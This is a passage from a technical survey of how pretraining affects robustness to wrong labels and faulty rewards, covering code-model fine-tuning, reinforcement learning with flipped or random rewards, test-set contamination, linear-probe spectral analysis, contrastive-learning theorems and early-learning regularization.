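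*MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) studied five models pretrained on code. The models had to summarize Python functions and identify the purpose of code changes, such as fixing a bug. The researchers replaced up to 15% of the summaries with random words and up to 15% of the purpose labels with wrong ones.

| Model and parameters | Summaries: clean / 15% noise | Purpose of change: clean / 15% noise |
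|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 0.12 billion | 18.2 / 17.7 | 69.4 / 56.8 |
| CodeT5+, 0.22 billion | 17.7 / 16.9 | 68.2 / 61.3 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 14.8 / 11.5 | 68.8 / 59.6 |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 14.7 / 13.6 | 68.5 / 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.6 billion | 10.9 / 2.7 | 58.7 / 44.8 |

The three largest models are about the same size and were all fine-tuned with LoRA at the same rank. Yet in the summary task, StarCoder2 lost about 7% of its score and Qwen2.5-Coder lost about 76%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that StarCoder2 may be more robust because its pretraining data were more varied and noisy, but they did not test this. The purpose scores are less reliable because that dataset has only 700 training and 88 test examples.

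Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will resist wrong labels early in training. In the purpose task with 5% or 10% noise, CodeLlama's average loss on wrong labels rose to a peak around the fifth epoch before falling, so its predictions moved away from those labels at first. StarCoder2 had a larger peak, while Qwen2.5-Coder's loss on wrong labels fell from the first epoch. CodeLlama's peak disappeared at 15% noise.

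The MANTRA method drops training examples whose losses remain high after a few epochs. At 15% noise, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder's summary score from 2.7 to 9.5. In Zhao and colleagues' results, it lowered CodeLlama's summary scores at every noise level, slightly at some and clearly at others, although they write that it improved every model.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is another way to train a language model on faulty feedback. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program usually gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, a common training algorithm, then calculates an advantage for each answer:

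advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A wrong answer key acts like a wrong label because it rewards wrong answers.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For a randomly chosen share of the questions, they swapped the rewards for correct and incorrect answers. With rewards swapped on 40% of the questions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training collapsed when they swapped the rewards on 50% of the questions.

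This tolerance does not have to come from pretraining, because the average reward still favours correct answers when fewer than half the rewards are flipped. If a share p is flipped, a correct answer gets 1 − p on average and a wrong one gets p. The difference, 1 − 2p, is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. Majority-correct labels favour the true class in the same way. But the base model also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B tolerated the noise poorly. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to study more generally when faulty checking slows learning and when it reverses it.

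*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with random rewards, giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1 regardless of its content. After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 points when the researchers rewarded answers that matched labels they believed to be wrong. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

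They argued that training reinforced a habit the model had learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. After training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with faulty rewards.

### Why random rewards might help

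The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a word at 0.60 can rise to 0.72, but a word at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates might therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, which helps if those habits are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and attributes the gains to the strength of the base model. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

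A third explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that faulty rewards activate memorized answers, and identifies layers involved in the shift from reasoning to recall.

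Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only made up for this drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with ordinary prompting. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, Lv and colleagues report a starting score of 5%, while Shao and colleagues report 41.6%.

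In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the labels Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong were correct. They removed the problems with those labels and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels. Its score was about the same as that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had learned little from the wrong labels beyond the expected format.

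In the same study, training with random numbers as the answer key lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points compared with the base model. This does not refute the result for random rewards, because a random answer key consistently rewards one wrong answer to each question, while random rewards favour no particular answer.

Real human errors were harmful too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five base models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

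### Does the effect depend on pretraining?

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that pretraining makes language models more robust to wrong labels. They took copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining, all with the same architecture and size, and trained each for 500 steps. They generated new arithmetic problems so the model could not have memorized the answers. The table gives accuracy before training and the average gains in percentage points.

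| Stage of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | close to zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

The two entries given in words are rough descriptions, not reported averages. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads. Mid-training follows pretraining and uses more carefully selected and task-focused data. Correct rewards became useful by the end of pretraining, but random rewards gave a large average gain only after mid-training began.

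Even then, the gain was unstable. Four of the eight runs at the third stage reached 59% to 77.5%, and they account for most of the average. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

A second experiment tested whether the later copy gained more only because it wrote better answers. Mao and colleagues trained the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When trained on the earlier copy's answers, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When trained on the later copy's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because the later copy gained more from the same answers, the difference must lie partly in the model being trained.

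The effect of random rewards thus depends on pretraining, but it is unclear which part matters, because mid-training both added data and changed the type of data. Leaked test problems may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, though they cannot explain OLMo-2's gains on new problems.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies of larger models compares a pretrained model with an identical one trained from scratch on the same noisy labels. Such a comparison would be of little use at full size, because a model trained from random weights on 10,000 reviews would probably do badly even with clean labels, so noise could not lower its accuracy much.

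A practical alternative is to compare copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune each copy on the same examples at several noise rates, with several random seeds, and check whether later copies lose less accuracy relative to their own clean-label scores. Mao and colleagues did something close to this for rewards, but the 2026 fine-tuning study and MANTRA used only models that had finished pretraining. Those two studies show that pretrained language models can lose a lot of accuracy to wrong labels, but not how much pretraining reduced that drop in accuracy.

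## Why a classifier on pretrained features averages out random errors

In the image experiments, pretraining protected best against random errors. A linear probe is the simplest case to explain because the representation stays frozen. The probe resists random errors when the true classes account for the largest differences between the representations.

### How a linear fit treats strong and weak directions

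Suppose a pretrained model describes each of n training images with p numbers. These form a matrix F with n rows and p columns. The labels form a vector y, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model, finds the weights w that

minimize ‖y − Fw‖² + β‖w‖²

The first term measures how far the fitted labels Fw are from the given labels. The second penalizes large weights, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

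A singular value decomposition splits F into separate directions. Each direction has a singular value sᵢ, which is large if the representations vary a lot along it. Each image also has a position along the direction, and these n positions, scaled to unit length, form a vector uᵢ. Ridge regression fits each direction separately:

Fw = Σᵢ [sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + β)] (uᵢ · y) uᵢ

uᵢ · y is the part of the labels that lies along direction i, and the factor in square brackets is the share of that part that the model fits. With β = 1, the model fits 99% of the part along a direction with sᵢ² = 100, but only 1% along a direction with sᵢ² = 0.01.

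True labels tend to lie along strong directions if pretraining has already separated the classes. For example, if dogs and trucks form two distant clusters, the representations vary a lot along the line between the clusters, and an image's position on that line indicates its class.

Random errors have no such relation to the representations. If the errors are independent and have variance v, their expected squared size along each uᵢ is also v, however strong or weak that direction is. The sum of their squares is therefore spread evenly over all n directions in which the labels can vary, and a model that fits only k of those directions fits about k/n of the total.

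### An example with 1,000 labels

If 1,000 training images have labels of +1 or −1 and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, an image whose true label is +1 has an average observed label of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The signal shrinks from 1 to 0.4 but keeps its sign. The observed label is 0.6 above this average when it is correct and 1.4 below it when it is incorrect, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84.

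Suppose a model fits k directions completely and ignores the rest, and those k directions contain the whole pattern of true labels. The model keeps the full signal of 0.4, and the noise it fits has an average variance of 0.84k/n. The table shows how often the fitted label has the wrong sign, assuming each image has equal influence on the fit and the combined errors from other images follow a bell curve.

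| Directions fitted (k) | Variance of fitted noise | Wrong among mislabelled images | Wrong among correctly labelled images | Wrong among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0084 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.084 | 17% | 5% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.42 | 74% | 6% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 30% |

With 10 directions, the model predicts the true label for almost every training image, including the 300 mislabelled ones, but with 1,000 directions it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones.

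In the case of 10 directions, if the images form ten tight clusters of 100, the fitted label of an image is the average label in its cluster. This average has an expected size of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, so its sign, which matches the majority label in the cluster, is almost never wrong.

Each image's own label has an average weight of k/n in its fitted label, so the weight rises from 1% with 10 directions to 50% with 500. At 50%, the average fitted label of a mislabelled image is 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.3, so the model usually repeats the error.

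### Regularization and the amount of data

Real representations vary at least a little in every direction, so the number of directions that matter depends on β. Suppose 10 directions have sᵢ² = 100 and the other 990 have sᵢ² = 0.1. With β = 10, the model fits 91% of the part of the labels that lies along the 10 strong directions and 1% of the part along the weak ones. It fits about as much noise as a model that fits 8 directions completely. With β = 0.01, it also fits 91% of the part along the weak directions, and it fits as much noise as a model that fits 828 directions completely. The same frozen representation can therefore keep the classifier from fitting most of the label noise or allow it to memorize wrong labels, depending on β.

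More data also helps, because a classifier on p numbers per image can fit noise in at most p directions, however many labels there are. With 512 numbers per image, even an unpenalized least-squares fit matches only about 1% of the noise energy in 50,000 labels, but it can match 10% in 5,000 labels.

This is probably one reason linear probes did so well on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Zhu and colleagues trained the probes on Wei and colleagues' human labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the majority-vote labels and for the label set with the most errors.

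| Input to the linear classifier | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised on CIFAR images | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 numbers, about 4% of the number of labels. Wei and colleagues' ordinary network scored 77.7% on the 40% set. Zhu and colleagues got the best results then known on this benchmark with the linear approach, without any correction for label noise. But human errors are not random, so k/n can explain only part of the result.

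### A direct test on ImageNet features

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested the argument by changing the number of directions a probe could use. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and computed representations of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without using labels, they ranked the directions by how much the representations varied along them. They trained logistic regression probes on the top-ranked directions.

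The class information lay in very few directions. In all three networks studied, the first 40 directions held at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages. Variation within classes was more spread out, and even the first 60 directions held only 59% to 73% of the total variance.

The table gives test accuracy for two of the networks under symmetric noise. The last two columns show the gain, in percentage points, from using only leading directions or only randomly chosen ones, with the best number of directions in each case.

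| Network and numbers per image | Noise | All directions | Best number of leading directions | Gain, leading | Gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 512 | 0% | 82.6 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, 512 | 20% | 73.6 | 79.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18, 512 | 40% | 64.0 | 76.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 1,280 | 0% | 88.8 | 88.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 1,280 | 20% | 68.3 | 86.1 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
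| EfficientNet-B0, 1,280 | 40% | 49.0 | 85.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 |

The probes did best with all directions when the labels were clean, but with only about 40 to 60 when the labels were noisy. At 40% noise, EfficientNet-B0 lost almost 40 points when its probe used every direction, and restricting the probe to fewer directions recovered nearly all of that loss. EfficientNet-B0 may have lost more than ResNet-18 because its longer representation makes it easier for a probe to fit errors.

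Random directions also helped, so part of the gain comes from having fewer weights to fit. The leading directions helped more because they keep almost all the class information.

Tuning the penalty on large weights worked better than cutting off the weak directions. When Wang and Zhang used 1,000 clean images to choose the penalty's strength, a probe with all directions scored 85.9% on EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise. A probe with the default penalty and a well-chosen number of leading directions scored 84.1%. This fits the ridge formula, in which a suitable β suppresses the weak directions without discarding them. The collapse to 49.0% therefore occurred because the default penalty was too weak for 5,000 noisy labels.

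The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-100. At 20% noise the probe still did best with all directions, and at 60% the best restriction raised accuracy only from 28.7% to 33.0%. One likely reason is that separating 100 classes takes more directions than separating ten, so discarding directions loses more of the signal.

### Why contrastive pretraining produces strong class directions

The argument so far depends on the true classes lying along strong directions. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proved in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* that contrastive pretraining produces this structure under certain conditions.

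The proof uses an augmentation graph, whose nodes are all the altered versions of all images, such as crops, blurred copies and copies with changed colours. The link between two nodes is weighted by the probability that both come from the same randomly chosen original. Two crops of one dog photograph therefore have a strong link, while a crop of a dog and a crop of a truck have almost no link.

Contrastive training can be understood as compressing this graph. Building on work by HaoChen and colleagues (2021), Xue and colleagues used a contrastive loss that is lowest when the representation F makes FFᵀ as close as possible to the normalized matrix of link weights. Images with strong links therefore get similar representations.

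The theory divides each class into sub-classes, as apples and oranges might be sub-classes of fruit. It makes two assumptions about them:

- Sub-classes are compact. For any three altered images x, x′ and x″ from the same sub-class, the link between x and x″ and the link between x′ and x″ differ by a factor of at most 1 + δ.
- Sub-classes are distinguishable. A link between images from different sub-classes is at most ξ times as strong as a link within a sub-class.

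Both δ and ξ must be small. The ideal case, where both are zero, shows why. With six images in two sub-classes of three, the normalized matrix has two 3 × 3 blocks with 1/3 in every entry, and zeros everywhere else. Each block has one eigenvalue of 1 and two of 0, so F has exactly two nonzero singular values, both 1. Each strong direction is constant within one sub-class and zero outside it. Since all images in a sub-class have the same true label, combining these directions reproduces the true labels exactly.

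Theorem 4.3 extends this to small positive δ and ξ. With m sub-classes, F has m large singular values, and the rest have a sum of order √δ + ξ. The true labels still lie mostly along the m directions with large singular values.

### The bound on the error

Theorem 4.4 applies the ridge formula to this representation. It assumes that the noise added to the labels is Gaussian with variance σ², and bounds the average squared difference between fitted and true labels on the training images:

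error ≤ (β/(1 + β))² + O(δ + ξ) + σ²(m/n)/(1 + β)² + σ² O((√δ + ξ)/β)

O(δ + ξ) is a quantity at most proportional to δ + ξ when both are small. The first two terms are the bias, the part of the true labels that the model misses. The first term grows with β because the penalty also shrinks the fit along strong directions. The last two terms are the variance, which comes from fitting noise. The third term contains the same k/n ratio as the example, with the m sub-classes as the k directions. The fourth term comes from the weak directions and grows as β falls.

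The best β lies between √δ + ξ and 1, where it suppresses the weak directions but barely affects the strong ones. With β = 0.1, ten sub-classes, 1,000 images and σ² = 1, the first and third terms are each about 0.008. If δ and ξ are not small, no such β exists, and the model either misses some of the true pattern or fits a lot of noise.

### How many wrong labels the classifier can tolerate

Theorem 4.5 deals with actual wrong labels. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong, and let c be the largest share of any sub-class's errors that go to a single wrong class. With distinguishable sub-classes (ξ = 0), the classifier predicts the true label of every training image as long as

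α < 1 / (1 + c × n_max/n_min) − O(√δ/β)

where n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-classes. If all sub-classes are the same size and δ = 0, the limit depends only on c:

| Type of error, ten classes | c | Largest tolerable share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1/9 | 90% |
| Half of a sub-class's errors go to one class | 1/2 | 67% |
| All of a sub-class's errors go to one class | 1 | 50% |

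These limits follow from the vote within each sub-class. The true label has a share of 1 − α and the most common wrong label has a share of αc, so the true label wins if 1 − α > αc. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues derived the same 90% limit for the best possible predictor of noisy labels.

The theorem's condition on sub-class size is stricter than necessary. The proof compares the correct votes in the smallest sub-class with the wrong votes in the largest. But if the sub-classes are fully separate, an image receives votes only from its own sub-class, so the sizes of the others should not matter.

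In another respect, the theorem's claim is too strong. It defines α as the share of wrong labels in the whole training set, but the proof in effect requires that share to hold within each sub-class. If there are ten equal sub-classes and every label in one of them is wrong, only 10% of all labels are wrong. That is far below either limit, yet the classifier will get that whole sub-class wrong.

### Where the assumptions can fail

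The proofs assume that pretraining reaches the global minimum of the contrastive loss, which training in practice does not guarantee. Xue and colleagues argue that larger networks trained for longer get closer to it.

Their theorems also concern how accurately a model predicts the true labels of its training images, not how accurately it labels new ones. In their experiments with linear probes on CIFAR, the two accuracies rose and fell together, especially at high noise. The example with 1,000 labels suggests why. When a model fits few directions, an image's own label has little influence on its prediction, so it hardly matters whether the image was in the training set.

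A more serious problem arises when the classes do not match the clusters. If a cluster contains two classes, a vote gives every image in it the more common label, even without label noise. This can happen when the image alterations used in pretraining erase the difference between two classes. Changing colours, for example, could put ripe and unripe tomatoes in the same cluster. Khanal and colleagues suspected a similar problem when SimCLR did badly on chest X-rays.

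The number of sub-classes, m, also matters. In the proofs, links between different sub-classes can disturb the strong directions in proportion to m^2.5 × ξ. The factor m^2.5 is about 316 for ten sub-classes and 100,000 for a hundred. These are worst-case figures, but Xue and colleagues did find that linear probes were less robust to the same noise rate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

A linear probe can perform badly when classes overlap, as they do in skin images. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained probes on frozen DINOv2 representations of ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

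| Label noise | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 10% | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 57.4 |
| 40% | 40.9 | 48.1 |

DINOv2 represents each image with 768 numbers, which is about 4% of the number of training examples (17,732), so the probe could memorize few of the wrong labels. Its score still fell by 10 points when only 10% of the labels were wrong. The probe scored 62.2% with clean labels, which suggests that DINOv2's features did not separate the classes well.

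Rare diagnoses probably made this worse. The most common class has 12,875 images and the rarest, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, has 239. Applied to the whole collection, 40% symmetric noise would put the dermatofibroma label on about 1,400 images of other conditions and leave only about 140 correct ones. Those 140 would still be the majority in their area if the rare class formed its own tight cluster, but wrong labels can outnumber them if it overlaps with common classes. The rare classes may also explain why symmetric noise did more damage than asymmetric noise, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Asymmetric errors went only to similar diagnoses, so they did not add large numbers of wrong labels to every rare class.

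### Errors that depend on the image

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave a proof before Xue and colleagues did, in a paper now titled *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021). Their proof does not use contrastive learning. It shows that when the labels of two classes flip at the same rate, below 50%, a linear classifier has the same decision boundary with noisy labels as with clean ones.

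Flipping labels at the same rate in both classes pulls every probability towards one half but not past it, so the boundary between the classes does not move. With 30% of labels flipped, an image that belongs to the first class with probability 0.9 carries that class's label with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. An image with a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

A second theorem by Cheng and colleagues assumes that the representations follow a Gaussian distribution. Xue and colleagues objected that nothing in self-supervised learning justifies this assumption, and tried to derive the structure of the representations from an augmentation graph instead.

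Neither proof covers errors that vary from image to image within a sub-class. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, 60% instance-dependent noise reduced the accuracy of a classifier on frozen features to 25.7%. Training on a smaller, down-sampled set raised accuracy to 82.1%.

*Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to instance-dependent noise, where label errors depend on the image. They argue that contrastive pretraining makes clusters tighter and farther apart, and that label errors become evenly distributed over the representations within each true class. These errors can then behave like random ones.

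In the earlier example of blurred dogs, annotators called 95% of the sharp dogs "dog" but 65% of the blurred ones "cat". Contrastive training commonly includes blurring, so the network learns to give sharp and blurred versions of a picture similar representations. If all the dogs fall in one cluster, 60% of its labels are "dog" and the majority vote is correct, but if the blurred dogs form a separate cluster, the vote there is "cat". The benefit therefore depends on whether the representation ignores the feature that caused the errors.

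### Accuracy after contrastive pretraining

Xue and colleagues also measured how much contrastive pretraining helps in practice. They pretrained a small network, ResNet-32, with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR images and fine-tuned all its layers on noisy labels. They compared this with methods designed for noisy labels, and also combined pretraining with two of those methods, ELR and Mixup. ELR penalizes predictions that move away from the network's earlier ones, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

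| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric: 20% / 50% / 80% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric: 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric: 20% / 50% / 80% | CIFAR-100, asymmetric: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 89.7 / 84.5 / 40.7 | 86.3 | 64.0 / 53.4 / 15.1 | 54.4 |
| ELR | 90.6 / 87.7 / 69.5 | 86.6 | 63.6 / 52.5 / 23.4 | 59.7 |
| SimCLR alone | 88.8 / 82.8 / 72.0 | 83.5 | 63.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 | 52.4 |
| SimCLR and Mixup | 90.8 / 84.6 / 74.8 | 87.5 | 64.4 / 55.5 / 30.3 | 55.5 |
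| SimCLR and ELR | 91.3 / 89.1 / 77.7 | 89.7 | 64.7 / 55.6 / 35.9 | 63.6 |

At 80% symmetric noise, SimCLR pretraining alone beat every specialised method tested without it. The lead on CIFAR-10 was small, at 72.0% accuracy against 69.5% for ELR, whose results varied by about 5 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, the lead was 13 points. At 20% noise, SimCLR alone did slightly worse than the best specialised methods, and with asymmetric noise it did clearly worse than ELR.

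Specialised methods also gained most from pretraining at high noise. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, pretraining raised the accuracy of Crust, which selects examples that appear correctly labelled, from 33.8% to 77.9%. Such methods rely on what a network learns before it starts memorising errors, which happens early at high noise. Szczecina and colleagues call this the "warm-up obstacle".

With SimCLR and Mixup at 80% symmetric noise, replacing ResNet-32 with ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many parameters, raised accuracy from 74.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 69.4% on CIFAR-100. With 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy rose by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. Xue and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since a larger network can get closer to the minimum of the contrastive loss. But ResNet-34 would probably also be more accurate with clean labels, which the comparison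 does not include.

They repeated the test with real label errors, using 66,000 images in 50 classes from WebVision, a collection of image search results labeled with the search terms.

| Method | Accuracy on WebVision | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| ELR | 76.3 | 68.7 |
| SimCLR alone | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| SimCLR and Mixup | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| SimCLR and ELR | 79.5 | 71.2 |

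Pretraining added 3 to 5 points to ELR and Mixup on WebVision, but SimCLR alone did not beat ELR. As with asymmetric noise on CIFAR, pretraining improved specialised methods but did not replace them.

These results do not test the theorems directly, because the theorems apply to a frozen representation and all layers of these networks were trained. Xue and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR and found that training all layers usually gave higher test accuracy, but the networks eventually overfitted the wrong labels, especially at high noise. They link the delay in overfitting to changes that pretraining makes in the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how sensitive its outputs are to its weights. The ridge formula alone cannot explain this delay, because fine-tuning changes the representation and therefore its strong and weak directions.

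## Why pretrained networks memorize wrong labels later

A linear probe resists wrong labels because it can fit few of them. Fine-tuning all the weights removes that limit, since the network can usually fit every label eventually. If pretraining still protects a fine-tuned network, one possible reason is that the network learns the true pattern early and memorizes the errors much later.

### Patterns before errors

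In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels replaced by random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

The team also measured the share of validation images whose predicted class flips after a change too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to memorizing the random labels. A network that fits an isolated wrong label has to bend its decision boundary around one image, so more images end up close to a boundary.

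Another test compared 100 networks after one epoch of training, each with different starting weights. With true labels, many images were classified correctly by almost every network or by almost none, which suggests that the easy images follow simple shared patterns. Images differed much less in difficulty when the labels were random.

### Why correct labels lose their influence

Networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the training label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for a class is p − y, where p is the model's probability for that class and y is 1 if the label names the class and 0 otherwise. An example therefore has little influence on training once the model gives its label a probability near 1.

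Suppose there are two classes, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the model gives the true class the same probability p on every image. Each correct label pulls the model towards the true class with strength 1 − p, and each wrong label pulls it away with strength p. The average pull towards the true class is 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p.

| Probability of the true class | Pull of each correct label | Pull of each wrong label | Net pull towards the true pattern |
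|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

At the start of training, every label produces an equally large gradient, and the correct labels determine the direction of the update because there are more of them. Once the predicted probability of the correct class reaches 0.7, the gradients on the shared pattern cancel. The model can then reduce its loss only by using features that distinguish one image from another, and on those features each wrong label produces a gradient more than twice as large as a correct one does.

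The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes how, early in training, the gradients from mislabelled examples are inconsistent and partly cancel, while those from a pattern shared by a class add up.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear classifier goes through both phases. Their data form two clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on v and −v, and each of the n labels is random with probability Δ, so a share Δ/2 is wrong. If the clouds are narrow enough and d/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, then for large n and d there is almost certainly a time T with these properties:

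- Until T, training moves the classifier largely along v, the direction that separates the true classes. At T, the classifier is more accurate on the mislabelled examples than it was at the start.
- Between the start and T, the pull of correctly labelled examples shrinks and the pull of mislabelled ones grows.
- With unlimited further training, the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

With 30% wrong labels and 1,000 examples, the theorem requires between 700 and 1,000 dimensions. The classifier needs this many to memorize the wrong labels because it fits them using directions at right angles to v. The theorem guarantees only some improvement on mislabelled examples, possibly a small one, but it shows that early learning is possible without a deep network.

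### A regularizer that preserves early learning

Liu and colleagues used this analysis to design ELR (early-learning regularization), one of the methods that earlier sections compared with pretraining. ELR adds a term to the loss for each image:

λ log(1 − p · t)

Here p is the vector of the model's current class probabilities, t is a running average of its past probabilities for the same image, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as p and t agree more closely, so minimizing it keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

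For example, suppose the model gives a mislabelled image's true class a probability of 0.9, and the running average is also 0.9. Cross-entropy alone gives a gradient of 0.9 on the true class's score, so training would lower that score. The ELR term adds −0.4λ, which is −1.2 when λ = 3, the value Xue and colleagues used. The total is then −0.3, so training raises the score instead. For a correctly labelled image with the same probabilities, the ELR term changes the gradient from −0.1 to −1.3, so the image regains the influence on training that it had lost.

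In tests with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, ELR raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% symmetric label noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 20 points with 40% noise, but by only 12 points, to 29.8%, with 80%. ELR depends on the network's early predictions, which are poor when most labels are wrong and each class has few images.

### Strong directions first

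The singular values from the previous section explain how long each phase lasts. Take the same linear model Fw, but train it without a penalty, by gradient descent in very small steps from zero weights. With the loss ½‖y − Fw‖², the part of the labels along direction i that the model has not yet fitted shrinks at a rate of sᵢ². After training for time t, the model has fitted this share of it:

1 − exp(−sᵢ²t)

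The table applies this to the earlier example with 10 strong directions (sᵢ² = 100) and 990 weak ones (sᵢ² = 0.1). The last column gives the fitted noise as the number of directions a model would have to fit completely to absorb the same amount.

| Training time t | Fitted along strong directions | Fitted along weak directions | Noise fitted, in whole directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1% | 10 |
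| 1 | 100% | 10% | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 406 |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 987 |

Stopping training at time t works much like a ridge penalty of β = 1/t. If the true labels lie along the strong directions, the model learns them long before it fits much of the noise. The length of this delay depends on the weak directions. If their sᵢ² were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model would take ten times as long to fit the same amount of noise.

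Linear networks with several layers also learn the directions with large singular values first. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites work by Saxe and colleagues for this result.

### A guarantee for early stopping

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. In the setup, the inputs form K clusters of about equal size, and all points in a cluster have the same true class. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least δ between any two classes. Within each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong.

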